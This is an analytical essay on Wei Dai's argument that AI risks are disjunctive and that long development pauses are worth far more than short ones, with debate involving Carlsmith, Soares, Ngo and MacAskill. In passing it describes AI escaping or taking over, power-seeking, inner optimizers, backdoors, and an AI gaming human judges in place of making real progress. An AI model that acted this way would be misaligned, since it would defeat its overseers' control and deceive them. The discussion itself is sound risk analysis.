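# Wei Dai on the many separate risks from AI and the value of a long pause

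## Dai's list of AI risks and what it means to call them disjunctive

As companies build steadily more capable artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers who fear the result have called for a pause in development or a deliberate slowdown. The usual case for delay is that safety work needs time to catch up. How much a delay helps depends partly on how many separate problems people have to fix before it ends. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for the early digital-cash proposal b-money and for many years of writing on decision theory and AI safety, thinks there are a great many such problems.

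In November 2025 Dai published a list of the problems in AI risk that Dai had tried to make "legible", meaning easier for other people to understand and take seriously. In a single-line entry, Dai describes AI risks as "highly disjunctive" and infers from this a "surprisingly low value from short pauses/slowdowns compared to longer ones". Most of the risks Dai has in mind appear in an earlier list, from 2019.

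### Disjunctive and conjunctive risk

A risk is disjunctive if any one of several things going wrong is enough to cause the disaster, and conjunctive if all of them have to go wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that a disjunctive disaster is at least as probable as the most likely of its conditions, while a conjunctive disaster is at most as probable as the least likely of them. Real disasters often mix the two, for example when either A and B together or C alone would be enough.

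Suppose that AI could ruin the future in ten ways, that each has a 10% chance of happening, and that any one is enough. If the ten are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one happens. If all ten have a single cause and always happen together, the chance of ruin is only 10%. If no two can happen together, the chances add up to 100%. The total risk can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100% depending on how the separate risks are related, and a list of them is little help in estimating the total without that information.

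The best-known conjunctive model of AI risk is Joseph Carlsmith's. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, breaks the case for worry into six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) it becomes feasible to build AI systems that plan, act and understand their strategic position; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power over humans than systems that would but still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved.

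All six premises have to hold, so the combined probability falls quickly even if each is fairly likely. Six steps at 60% each give less than 5%. Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 was about 5%, and more and less pessimistic settings of the premises gave 0.1% to 40%. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to above 10%. In the online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, critics raised what they call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which anyone who keeps adding steps and gives each a middling probability will drive the answer towards zero whatever the truth is. A commenter with forecasting experience replied that people can just as easily make the opposite mistake, hearing of several paths to a disaster, none of them very improbable, and concluding too quickly that the disaster is likely.

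Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, reversed Carlsmith's structure in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), posted under the name So8res. He argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In this model, there must be a workable plan for deploying AGI safely, and a leading organisation must know of the plan and have time to carry it out. Researchers must notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and staff must keep the technology from leaking. Failure at almost any point means ruin, and Soares put the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive at more than 90%.

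Soares conceded that these factors are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to clear one hurdle will probably clear others, and that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. The chance of survival is therefore higher than multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest. Soares remained pessimistic because the common factor, humanity's general competence, looked so poor, and cited the American government's handling of COVID-19 as an example. One reader objected that the model skips a step by assuming that an early rogue AI would win.

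Any conjunctive model of disaster is logically also a disjunctive model of safety. If disaster requires all six of Carlsmith's premises to hold, the failure of any one prevents it. Carlsmith and Soares differ in their judgement of whether, in the real world, several things must all go wrong to cause a catastrophe or any one of them would be enough.

Both of them also consider only one kind of disaster, in which misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) takes power. Soares leaves out misuse because the remaining risks would look moderate once people had cleared the other hurdles. Sotala (2018) had earlier used "disjunctive" to cover a wider range of routes to disaster. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* complained that most writers told one story, in which a laboratory builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes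 and takes over. Critics could fairly answer that such a detailed story was improbable, so Sotala varied each part of it. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it for profit, on principle or in desperation. It might stay officially confined while advising a corporation whose staff no longer dared to overrule it. It might not need to surpass humans in general, only to be very skilled at manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological weapons. With these alternatives, the argument no longer depends on one detailed story, but nearly all the scenarios still end with AI systems acting against human interests.

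### The list of 2019

Dai posted a much more varied collection, *The main sources of AI risk?*, on the AI Alignment Forum on 21 March 2019. It is now credited to Dai and Kokotajlo (2019). Sources of risk had become too numerous to keep in mind, and Dai wanted a list complete enough that, if nothing on it happened, humanity would have mostly eliminated existential risk from AI, as far as anyone could tell.

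Dai wrote the original 26 items in a couple of hours. Four more followed in June 2019, three of them suggested by readers, then three in 2020 and two in August 2021, for a total of 35. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, became co-author in January 2020 after offering to maintain the list. According to the comments under *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, Kokotajlo planned an encyclopedic version with a catchy name and a plausible example for every item, but made only an edit or two before admitting that the plan had stalled. Kokotajlo later suggested a giant Venn diagram instead, and a reader built a first version of a website, but neither became a finished replacement for the list.

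The list has no headings, and several items could sit under more than one, but they fall roughly into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical misalignment | 10 | Wrongly specified or wrongly learned goals; inner optimizers; coding errors; values that drift as an AI modifies itself |
| Philosophical error | 9 | Metaethical error; a wrong decision theory; mind crime; premature value lock-in |
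| Corruption of human values | 3 | Intentional corruption; unintentional corruption; persuasion tools that ruin collective reasoning |
| Competition and concentrated power | 10 | Too little time for safety work; extortion between AIs; gradual loss of human influence; control by a narrow group |
| Misuse and dangerous technology | 3 | Cheap weapons of mass destruction; many actors able to devastate civilisation; AI that speeds up risky technology faster than wisdom |

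Inner optimizers are a standard worry about technical misalignment. Training selects a model that performs well, but that model may itself search for ways to reach some goal, and the goal may match what the trainers wanted only in situations like those in training. Coding errors are a more mundane risk. Dai's example was an accidental minus sign in front of an AI's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it. Kokotajlo pointed to a real case in which OpenAI staff fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write what its human raters liked least.

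The philosophical items are the most characteristic of Dai. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true. If designers built a wrong answer to these questions into a powerful AI, the system could work exactly as planned and still destroy most of what matters. Dai lists metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people can answer its questions correctly, as a separate source of error. "Premature value lock-in" means fixing today's idea of the good in a utility function before people have finished thinking about it. "Mind crime" is harm done to simulated minds, which could happen if an AI models people or other creatures in such detail that the models can suffer.

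Corruption of human values can happen even when an AI does whatever its users ask, because the damage is to the users themselves. Someone might deliberately use AI to change what other people care about, but the corruption may also be unintended. In a later discussion, Dai gave the example of an AI that comes up with moral arguments that are wrong but psychologically convincing. The people it convinces then order their AIs to do terrible things. The item on persuasion tools, added in October 2020, extends the worry to whole societies that can no longer reason together.

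Even if their AIs have no flaws, humans and the AIs loyal to them may gradually lose influence if they are slower or more scrupulous than their rivals. In June 2019, Dai added a risk concerning human overseers, that the economics of AGI might concentrate power in very few hands. Another risk is that a religious or ideological group imposes its values on everyone else. Dai added the misuse items last, in August 2021. They draw on the idea of a "vulnerable world", in which a new tool, such as AI for research and development, lets many people cheaply build weapons that could destroy civilisation.

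Dai warned from the start that the list "isn't fully disjunctive", because some items are subcategories or causes of others. Weak global coordination, for example, is listed partly because it leads to too little time for safety work, which is a separate item. Cheap computing power is listed because it brings about "one or more of the above". The item on commitment races, in which AIs rush to bind themselves to threats or promises, carries a note that it overlaps with three others. Dai numbered many sources of risk separately just to make them more noticeable, and suggested that someone might eventually draw the list as a graph.

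The formula from the ten-risk example can't be applied to the 35 risks on Dai's list, because nothing in the list supports treating them as independent or giving each a 10% probability. Under those assumptions, the chance of at least one disaster would be 97%. A commenter suggested looking for simple remedies that each remove several risks. For instance, an AI that inspects code before running it might guard against both inner optimizers and mind crime, and such a remedy might also cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Another reader doubted that the inspection itself could be safe. Risks that share one fix behave more like one risk than several, which affects how much a long pause could achieve.

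### What counts as AI risk

Two of the original items begin with the words "Human-controlled AIs". In one, the AIs end up with wrong values because nobody steered their owners towards better philosophical thinking, and in the other they cause ethical disasters before their owners have reached moral maturity. Neither involves an AI seizing power. Dai said in 2020 that the end of the world was a lesser worry than a future in which humanity survives but good values control only a small part of the universe, or in which human values become so corrupted that the universe ends up serving something else.

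Many people in the field use "AI risk" more narrowly than this, as Dai found in January 2020. The Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarised interviews with four researchers who were fairly optimistic. One of them, the newsletter's writer Rohin Shah, estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra effort from longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future). Dai asked which risks this covered. He suggested that the interviewees might be using "AI risk" narrowly, might have overlooked some sources of risk, might have considered them and thought them not worth addressing, or might be worried about them but not have been asked. Shah said that his own answer was a mixture of the last two.

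Shah said he was also optimistic about the philosophical problems. He observed that all four interviewees seemed to have taken "AI risk" to mean technical accidents, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, and he thought most listeners would too. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, defended this narrow sense. He argued that a broad one would make conversations unclear, suggest to outsiders that all work on "AI risk" is equally worthwhile, and put off machine-learning researchers.

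Dai answered that the earliest careful use Dai could find defined the phrase as the risk of extinction caused by AI, whatever the route. Technical and philosophical problems also overlap, and Dai saw no point in drawing a contentious border between them. Barnett said the historical argument had mostly convinced him, though he still had some reservations. Shah doubted that a handful of people in a comment thread could change how everyone else talks.

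The wording changes which risks a probability covers. In June 2021 a commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* linked Dai's list and asked him for an estimate of all existential risk from AI. The commenter pointed out that defining a category narrowly excludes some dangers and lowers the estimate, which may give readers a false sense of security. Carlsmith had said plainly that the report dealt with one very specific worry among many.

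The Alignment Newsletter also reported an argument against long lists of large risks. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, reasoned that few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, since otherwise there would be no expected value left. A hundred such things would leave about 0.003% of the value. Any particular candidate should therefore start with a low probability. Christiano also listed several "saving throws", any one of which would avert disaster: there may be no real problem, modest effort may solve it, or people may agree not to build dangerous systems. He estimated that AI lowers the future's expected value by roughly 10%.

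Commenters found a gap in the first step of Christiano's argument. If some possible worlds are fragile and others robust, nearly all the expected value lies in the robust ones. That may be a good reason to act as if our world is robust, but it isn't evidence that it is. One commenter gave the example of someone falling from a 90-storey building. Most of the remaining expected value lies in the possibility that there is a net, but the person will almost certainly die. This objection seems right, and it means that Christiano's argument does little to shorten Dai's list.

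### Ngo's objection

In 2020, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the items on Dai's list deserve much belief. Ngo had called an AI "safer" if it was less agentic, meaning less inclined to pursue its own goals. Dai replied that the arguments for risk are highly disjunctive, so most types of AGI are probably unsafe, whether or not they are agentic, and only a few specific designs might be both feasible and safe.

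Ngo answered that almost all arguments about the distant future are bad, and that they deserve even moderate probability only after a lot of scrutiny. He said most of Dai's items had not received even one critical blog post, and he suspected a halo effect, in which a few well-examined arguments make the neglected ones seem more credible. He added that a reader faced with about thirty short, abstract entries does not know where to begin and may suspect that their average quality is low. He also asked whether Dai had tried to imagine each danger in a world where the others had turned out to be false.

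Dai wrote many of the items for a world in which AI develops without a sudden intelligence explosion and researchers succeed in making AI do what its operators intend. Ngo withdrew the question of whether Dai had considered such a world. The question was important because an item adds to a disjunctive risk only if it would still be dangerous after the other problems were solved.

They then disagreed about the burden of proof. Ngo thought it extraordinary to claim that AI could be more dangerous than anything before it even when it does what its operators want. Dai thought this would continue a trend in which civilisation's power to harm itself grows with its power in general. The examples Dai gave were two world wars, nuclear weapons, man-made pandemics and climate change, and no single technical fix would have removed those dangers either. Dai compared Ngo to someone before the nuclear age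 who would worry only about bombs that might ignite the atmosphere, because no other danger had yet been argued in enough detail.

Dai admitted he was too lazy and easily distracted to write long papers that answer every objection, and offered three short posts for Ngo to attack. In the first, Dai argued that AGI will greatly increase economies of scale by making coordination easy. Ngo expected differences in intelligence between AIs to matter more, and doubted that people would hand all their resources to one system. The second post was on metaphilosophy, and Ngo wasn't sure what Dai meant by "philosophy", since the description seemed to fit choosing a chess move equally well. In the third, Dai warned that AI might give people power faster than they could develop morally. Ngo asked what this would look like, and whether the problem was bad leaders or something nobody could handle.

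Another participant in the thread gave the example of someone who suddenly receives unlimited power. Most people have conflicting moral intuitions about something, and without time to work out which to keep, this person might make a terrible, irreversible choice. Ngo was not persuaded that great power makes irreversible moral catastrophe so easy. He imagined someone a thousand years ago warning that the future depended on "metatheology" or the corruption of honour, and he wanted Dai's concepts explained more clearly than anyone could have explained those.

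They also disagreed about how to continue. Dai wanted specific objections to answer, while Ngo thought that fixing short posts one objection at a time would never produce a sound argument. Ngo's complaint seems fair for metaphilosophy, where the concept is in doubt, and weaker for manipulation and concentrated power, which have many precedents in human history. But the complaint is only a reason to think that nobody had yet worked out how probable each item is, not that the items are false.

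## Dai's argument that a long pause is worth far more than a short one

Five years after the exchange with Ngo, Dai used the same idea, that AI can fail in many separate ways, to argue that a long pause is worth far more than a short one. He was responding to *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) by Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill urged the movement to take on neglected problems that would remain even if no AI ever seized power, including the welfare of AI systems, mass persuasion by AI, coups by a few people with AI's help, and the governance of space. He thought that together such problems matter at least as much as technical alignment and biological risks.

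The next day, Dai commented that without a pause lasting decades, people probably can't solve every one of these non-takeover risks or reduce it to an acceptable level. Dai gave three examples. Treating AI systems well may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, a notoriously hard philosophical problem. The economics of AGI may favour concentrated power so strongly that no good solution exists. Defending people against AI persuasion may require metaphilosophy, presumably because people must know what makes a philosophical argument sound before they can reliably tell sound arguments from merely convincing ones. Dai thought this could take at least several decades, judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

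The claim holds if even one of the problems remains open. If each of the three had an independent, even chance of being solved in time, the probability that at least one would remain unsolved would be 87.5%. But the three examples don't support a long pause equally. Metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics have each been active for more than a century without settling their main questions, so comparing metaphilosophy to them gives better evidence that it will be slow than that a few decades will be enough. And if AGI favours concentrated power whatever anyone does, thirty years of study may not produce a remedy either, which would be a reason not to build AGI at all.

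Dai also worried about the movement that MacAskill wanted to create. People tend to be overconfident about their own ideas. Once members' income, status and sense of identity depended on having good solutions to these problems, they might resist the conclusion that the problems need far more time, and a pause would become harder to agree on. Dai therefore wanted the movement to admit early on that it might not succeed without a pause. In a later comment, Dai attributed his self-doubt to early work in cryptography, where other people soon find the flaw in a scheme that its inventor thought secure, whereas philosophers rarely have their mistakes corrected so quickly.

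### Three sources of convexity

MacAskill replied with a logarithmic curve for the probability that the AI transition goes well, plotted against the length of the pause. On this curve the first months of a slowdown are worth most, and he asked whether Dai believed the opposite. Dai answered that the opening comment didn't depend on the curve's shape. This seems right, since a problem that takes thirty years to solve is still unsolved after two, whatever the shape. But Dai agreed that the shape might be a major difference between them, and gave three reasons to expect convexity, where each added year of pause gains more than the last.

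One is that if a near-best future (one that achieves most of the value that was possible) requires people to solve several problems correctly, solving one of them gains little while the others remain. The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in the comments on MacAskill's essay. Suppose there is a 90% chance that misaligned AI takes over, and a 90% chance that people squander most of the future even if it doesn't. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Removing either risk raises it to 10%, but halving both raises it to 30.25%. MacAskill agreed with the general point, but his own example had risks of 90% and 50%, where the chance of a near-best future is 50% after removing the larger risk and 41% after halving both.

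Ord was arguing for work on both problems at once, and wasn't discussing pauses. The example still supports Dai's argument, because a pause can give people more time to work on all the problems, whereas most research projects advance only one.

Dai's second reason is that enhanced human intelligence may arrive during the pause, with each maturing cohort speeding up work on the remaining problems. Dai didn't name a technology, but the word "cohort" suggests children born with greater abilities. They would need around twenty years to grow up, so a five-year pause would end before they could contribute. This argument depends on a technology that may not arrive, or may not help with philosophy as much as Dai hopes.

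The third reason is that humanity may at some point make enough intellectual progress to choose a nearly optimal policy on AI, for instance by realising that it should keep development paused until the overall risk is acceptable. People would then extend the pause for good reasons of their own, so nobody would need to have fixed its length in advance. The last bit of time needed to reach that threshold would therefore be worth a great deal, and a pause that ended a year too early would miss the benefit.

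Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, however, so the expected gain rises more gradually than it would if the threshold were known. If it were equally likely to fall in any of the next fifty years, each added year of pause would have the same 2% chance of reaching it, and the expected gain would rise in a straight line. The threshold alone gives increasing returns only if it is more likely to come late than early.

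### Four problems instead of one

For the first reason, Dai suggested comparing two curves, f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) and f^4. Dai didn't say what x measures, but years of pause is the natural reading. The subtracted fraction is then the chance that a problem is still unsolved, which starts at one half and halves every ten years. The curve f is the chance of success if there is one such problem, and f^4 is the chance if there are four equally hard, independent problems and people must solve them all.

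| Length of pause | One problem (f) | Gain over the last ten years | Four problems (f^4) | Gain over the last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | | 6.3% | |
| 10 years | 75% | 25 points | 31.6% | 25.4 points |
| 20 years | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 58.6% | 27.0 points |
| 30 years | 93.8% | 6.3 points | 77.2% | 18.6 points |

If there is only one problem to solve, each decade of a pause adds half as much as the decade before. But the second decade adds slightly more than the first when there are four problems, even though work on each one has the same diminishing returns.

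The difference is clearer for short pauses. A one-year pause adds 3.3 percentage points to f but only 1.9 to f^4. With one problem, a ten-year pause is worth about 7.5 times as much as a one-year pause, and with four problems it is worth almost 14 times as much. Percentage points are the right measure for choosing between a short pause and a long one, because they add up to the expected value of the future. In relative terms, the first year helps f^4 more, raising it by 30%, from 6.3% to 8.1%, while f rises by only 7%. A gain of 1.9 points is still large for one year, and the example gives no reason to refuse a short pause if a longer one isn't available.

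Dai left the example there and gave no general rule, but a little calculus supplies one. Write q for the chance that any given problem is still unsolved, and suppose that q shrinks at a constant rate k, as it does in Dai's function. With N problems, the chance of success is

S = (1 − q)^N.

An extra moment of pause raises S at the rate

S′ = k × Nq(1 − q)^(N−1).

The part after k is the probability that exactly one problem remains. This makes sense, because solving a problem turns failure into success only if it is the last one. Differentiating again gives

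S″ = k² × Nq(1 − q)^(N−2) × (Nq − 1).

Everything before the final bracket is positive, so the curve is convex only while Nq, the expected number of unsolved problems, is greater than one. While people can expect more than one problem to remain, time becomes more valuable as they make progress. After that it becomes less valuable, because they have probably finished already.

In Dai's example the expected number starts at two and falls to one after ten years, so each extra year is worth more than the last only for those ten years. During that time, the gain from a year grows from 1.9 points to 2.9. Each doubling of the number of problems extends this period by a decade, to 20 years for eight problems and 30 for sixteen. With two problems there is no such period.

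The same formula implies that the argument applies only to people who are fairly pessimistic. With four problems, the chance of success at the turning point is 31.6%, and it never exceeds about 37% at that point however many problems there are. Under these assumptions, someone who already puts the chance of a near-best future above 37% should expect diminishing returns from the first day of a pause.

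Dai wrote only that many problems can make the curve "convex or at least less concave". The weaker claim, that the curve is less concave, holds in this model for a pause of any length, because the value of an extra year always falls more slowly with several problems than with one. The third decade adds a quarter as much as the first if there is one problem, and nearly three quarters as much if there are four. These results assume that the problems are independent and that failing at any one ruins everything. Shared causes or partial losses would change the curve.

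Suppose that, from the twentieth year, enhanced intelligence lets researchers halve the remaining risk from each problem every five years instead of every ten. The third decade then gains 29.5 points instead of 18.6, which makes it the most valuable of the three. Dai's first two reasons therefore reinforce each other, because the second takes effect at about the time the first begins to weaken.

A working group has since studied pauses of this length. Its report, described in Weinberg's *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (2026), concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible if world leaders want one and can detect cheating. Some people favour long slowdowns for reasons other than Dai's. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years,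 because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. That could be true even if alignment were the only problem.

### Illegible problems and "plan A"

Whoever decides to end a pause may not know about all the problems. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back an AI until the problem is solved. A problem is illegible if they find it obscure or it falls into a common blind spot, so they may go ahead without a solution. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, introduced such problems as very important issues that hardly anyone has noticed.

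If leaders see only one of the four problems in the example, after ten years they will put the chance of success at 75% when it is really 32%. They will expect another decade to add 12.5 percentage points when it would add 27. They are therefore likely to end the pause too soon, when waiting is worth most. If researchers and funders also miss the other three problems and do no work on them, the chance of success will never rise above 12.5%, however long the pause lasts. Dai's argument for a long pause thus depends on people using the time to find and study the neglected problems.

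Dai argues that solving a legible safety problem removes a reason for delay, so it can bring forward the deployment of powerful AI and leave less time for the illegible problems. He says he arrived at this idea while trying to understand why he felt bad that Joseph Carlsmith was joining the AI company Anthropic to work on alignment. He thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. His 2025 list *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which contains his one-line claim about pauses, ends with the suggestion that decision makers should learn that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, and that it is therefore very risky to act only on the state of the visible ones.

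Dai mentions a counterargument, which he attributes to Paul Christiano, that solving legible problems sometimes helps researchers solve harder ones. For example, they may have to align today's models before they can learn to align much stronger ones. A reader of Dai's list suggested that if people have known about a problem for years and nobody can clearly describe how it would lead to catastrophe, it may not lead to one. This is a reasonable test for the more esoteric entries, but it is less convincing for manipulation or concentrated power, where the catastrophe is easy to describe.

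Another reader thought the companies would ignore a solution even if someone gave them one, because the market rewards them for other things. Dai agreed that markets are a problem and said people would have to override them, for example through international agreements and government bans.

This is part of why Dai calls pausing or stopping AI "plan A". Dai's plan B includes making AI systems better at philosophy so that they can help with the illegible problems, but this may not be feasible in the time available. The skills involved, such as reasoning precisely and noticing one's own confusion, are also close to general intelligence, so the work might speed up the technology that people are trying to make safe. And it is easier to build an AI that seems philosophically competent than one that is, which could create false confidence. Dai accepts that someone will have to solve this problem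 eventually, but would rather people tried when they are much smarter and understand philosophy better. In December 2025 a commenter, Will Aldred, asked how Dai would spend a billion dollars' worth of AI labour if no pause came. Dai replied that good strategic advice from AI might then matter even more than good philosophy, because people are terrible at strategy too.

### What the pause is for

In July 2026 Dai moved further from the usual case for delay, which is presumably that it gives researchers time to make AI safe. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) complained that "AI pause" leaves open how long the pause should last and what it is for. Dai thinks the deeper problem is that humans themselves aren't safe, and so can't safely build powerful AI, oversee it, or serve as the model for its values. Dai proposed a long process of correcting human flaws first, with no guarantee that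 it would work.

The post lists eight human flaws. People have no workable moral theory, since consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics have serious problems. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise it. Dai cites the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute as groups that tried to do enormous good while overrating their own judgement. Human morality is partly a status game that discourages careful thought in most places, and the desire for power and status drives people far more than they admit. Flattery and plausible philosophical arguments easily mislead them. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know even in principle how to fix many of these flaws. They also underestimate the connections between the human problems and the AI problems, and put too much hope in partial solutions, such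 as having the right people win the AI race.

That last flaw is close to the disjunctive argument, but the post weakens one of Dai's reasons for convexity. Dai chose these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or intelligence enhancement. If so, a brilliant new generation may not speed up the most important work much. Dai's main hope is instead that the progress people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on such things over a very long time could continue if nobody gains the power to derail it permanently.

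Progress of that kind would be far slower than in the numerical example. If the chance that a problem remains unsolved halved every hundred years instead of every ten, a ten-year pause would add just 1.9 points, and the convex stretch would last a century.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposed a "Long Reflection" on humanity's future. Dai objected that this name makes lack of time to think sound like the main problem. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that he regarded the Long Reflection and long self-correction as parts of the same thing, and that the process should ideally have thousands of years. Both want it to happen before anyone builds superintelligence. Ord would first protect humanity from other existential risks and then let it think. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure so early, because its flaws could lead it to settle on the wrong values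 or end the process too soon. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also wasn't sure how to make the claim that humans are bad at philosophy precise.

The post gives no way to tell when the correction is complete. One reader asked how anyone would know that humans had become safe, suspected that the answer was "never", and called the proposal a non-starter for that reason.

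## The case for short or late slowdowns, and Dai's replies

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of a pause comes long before anyone has to judge whether humans have become safe. He favours slowing the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI faster and faster, and he would like a pause when AI reaches human level. But he thinks the first months of a pause would do so much more good than the later decades that there is little reason to hold out for a very long one.

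### Why the first months might be worth most

MacAskill wants to stretch out a software-only intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that comes from AI improving AI software, without more hardware. He holds that the value of slowing it rises at most with the logarithm of its length. A logarithm grows by the same amount with every doubling. Stretching the explosion from six months to a year would then add at least as much value as stretching it from one decade to two, and another six months is far easier to achieve than another ten years.

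MacAskill suspects that returns fall off even faster than this. In most research the easy discoveries come first, and progress on a problem ends once it is completely solved, whereas a logarithm rises for ever. A short delay also makes events less likely to take people by surprise. It might be enough to bring society to what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a condition from which it can steer itself towards a very good future. Since nobody knows how hard the problems are, he sees no reason to assume that small delays do very little.

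The upper limit only means that the success curve must flatten eventually, which is less than MacAskill wants to show. The curve can still get steeper first. Dai's example with four problems is also capped at 100%, yet it is convex for ten years. The point about surprise is stronger, because Dai's function treats every year of work alike and leaves out what people gain just from having time to notice what is happening.

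MacAskill also disliked Dai's standard of solving each problem or reducing it to an acceptable level, and preferred to ask how much good an effort would do in expectation. By that standard, several measures would be worth taking without any delay, and none of them needs a philosophical breakthrough. Agreeing that AI systems must obey the law, or auditing models for hidden backdoors, would make an AI-assisted coup harder. People could also try to prevent extremely partisan AI advisers that only reinforce what their users already believe.

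### How ignorance produces a logarithm

MacAskill's appeal to uncertainty has a mathematical basis, which Owen Cotton-Barratt set out in 2014 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He began with problems where nobody can say even roughly how much work a solution will take, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligent machine.

Let D be the amount of work, in years, that will solve the problem. Someone with no idea of its scale has no reason to think that D is more likely to lie between one and ten than between ten and a hundred. Their beliefs should therefore spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, on which those two ranges have the same width. The spread can't continue for ever in both directions, because the probabilities would no longer add up to 100%. The version that the Global Priorities Project published therefore sets a lowest plausible difficulty, a, and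 a highest, b. The chance that x years of work are enough is then

P(x) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a).

MacAskill compares the value of extra time at different points in a range from six months to 512 years. The range contains ten doublings, and each adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from six months to a year therefore adds as much as going from ten years to twenty, so an extra month is worth twenty times as much in the first case. This follows from not knowing how hard the problem is, and doesn't require assuming that researchers run out of ideas.

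*How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* adds the fact that people may already have tried and failed. If they have put in x₀ years without success, the chance that the problem is still unsolved when the total reaches x is

(x₀/x)^α,

which is a Pareto distribution. Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed the same model for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI. The exponent α has to come from experience with other problems. If it is 0.1, successive doublings of the total effort add 6.7, 6.2 and 5.8 points, which is close to a logarithm. If it is 1, they add 50, 25 and 12.5, and the returns fall as quickly as MacAskill suspects.

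Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, said only that expected benefits should "often" grow in roughly this way, and there are clear exceptions. Suppose a task has one part of unknown difficulty and another that will certainly take 1,000 units of routine work. Effort below 1,000 units has no chance of completing the task, so the returns aren't even roughly logarithmic. One forum commenter gave the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for vaccinating billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

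Dai estimates that metaphilosophy will take "at least" several decades. If he is right, a two-year pause is too short to solve the problem. But the estimate is uncertain, and anyone who thinks metaphilosophy might be easier than it looks should expect some benefit from a short pause.

The result also depends on how much work people did before the pause, which the Pareto model includes in x. Suppose work continues at a steady rate and returns are logarithmic. For a problem that has had only six months of serious attention, a ten-year pause is worth 2.8 times as much as a one-year pause. For a problem that has had a century, as metaethics has, it is worth 9.6 times as much, and value rises almost in proportion to the pause's length. With logarithmic returns, ten years are never worth more than ten times one year, so the model can't produce Dai's convex curve. But for old problems, short pauses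 have very little special advantage.

MacAskill starts counting at the intelligence explosion because he expects AI to do much of the work during it. On that assumption, the long human record hardly matters, but it is the better guide if AI turns out to be poor at philosophy.

### Leaving the hard questions to AI

A reader of Dai's 2025 list thought its problems fell roughly into two categories, those that are compelling and already legible and "super-esoteric" ones that can wait until after people have built an aligned AI. The reader's example of the second category was *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, a post in which Dai speculates that humanity might be able to influence universes much larger than our own.

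Dai's N is the number of problems that people must solve before the pause ends, so it shrinks if AI can solve some of them later. Suppose people can rely on AI for two of the four problems in Dai's example. The chance of success with no pause rises from 6.3% to 25%, and the first year of a pause adds 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.9. The convex stretch disappears, so each year adds less than the one before. AI could therefore undermine Dai's conclusion without solving everything. But the remaining two problems may well be the hardest. If each has a 90% chance of being unsolved, the expected number of unsolved problems is 1.8, and the convex stretch returns.

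A problem can wait if people can undo the mistakes they make in the meantime. Population ethics can wait as long as nobody acts irreversibly on a wrong answer. But mass persuasion, an AI-assisted coup and the mistreatment of digital minds could all happen while people wait for AI to work out the philosophy. The reader's objection therefore removes some of the strangest entries from Dai's list, but few of those MacAskill wants people to work on.

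MacAskill suggested training AI on these problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, so that it could work on them months sooner than it otherwise would. He also wanted the most important decision makers to care about the problems and listen to the results. Dai replied that this could backfire badly, because human judgement is the only way to measure progress in philosophy, and an AI may find it easier to game that judgement than to make real progress. Researchers who use language models as judges in reinforcement learning apparently run into a similar problem all the time. Dai also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't, or shouldn't, trust the results.

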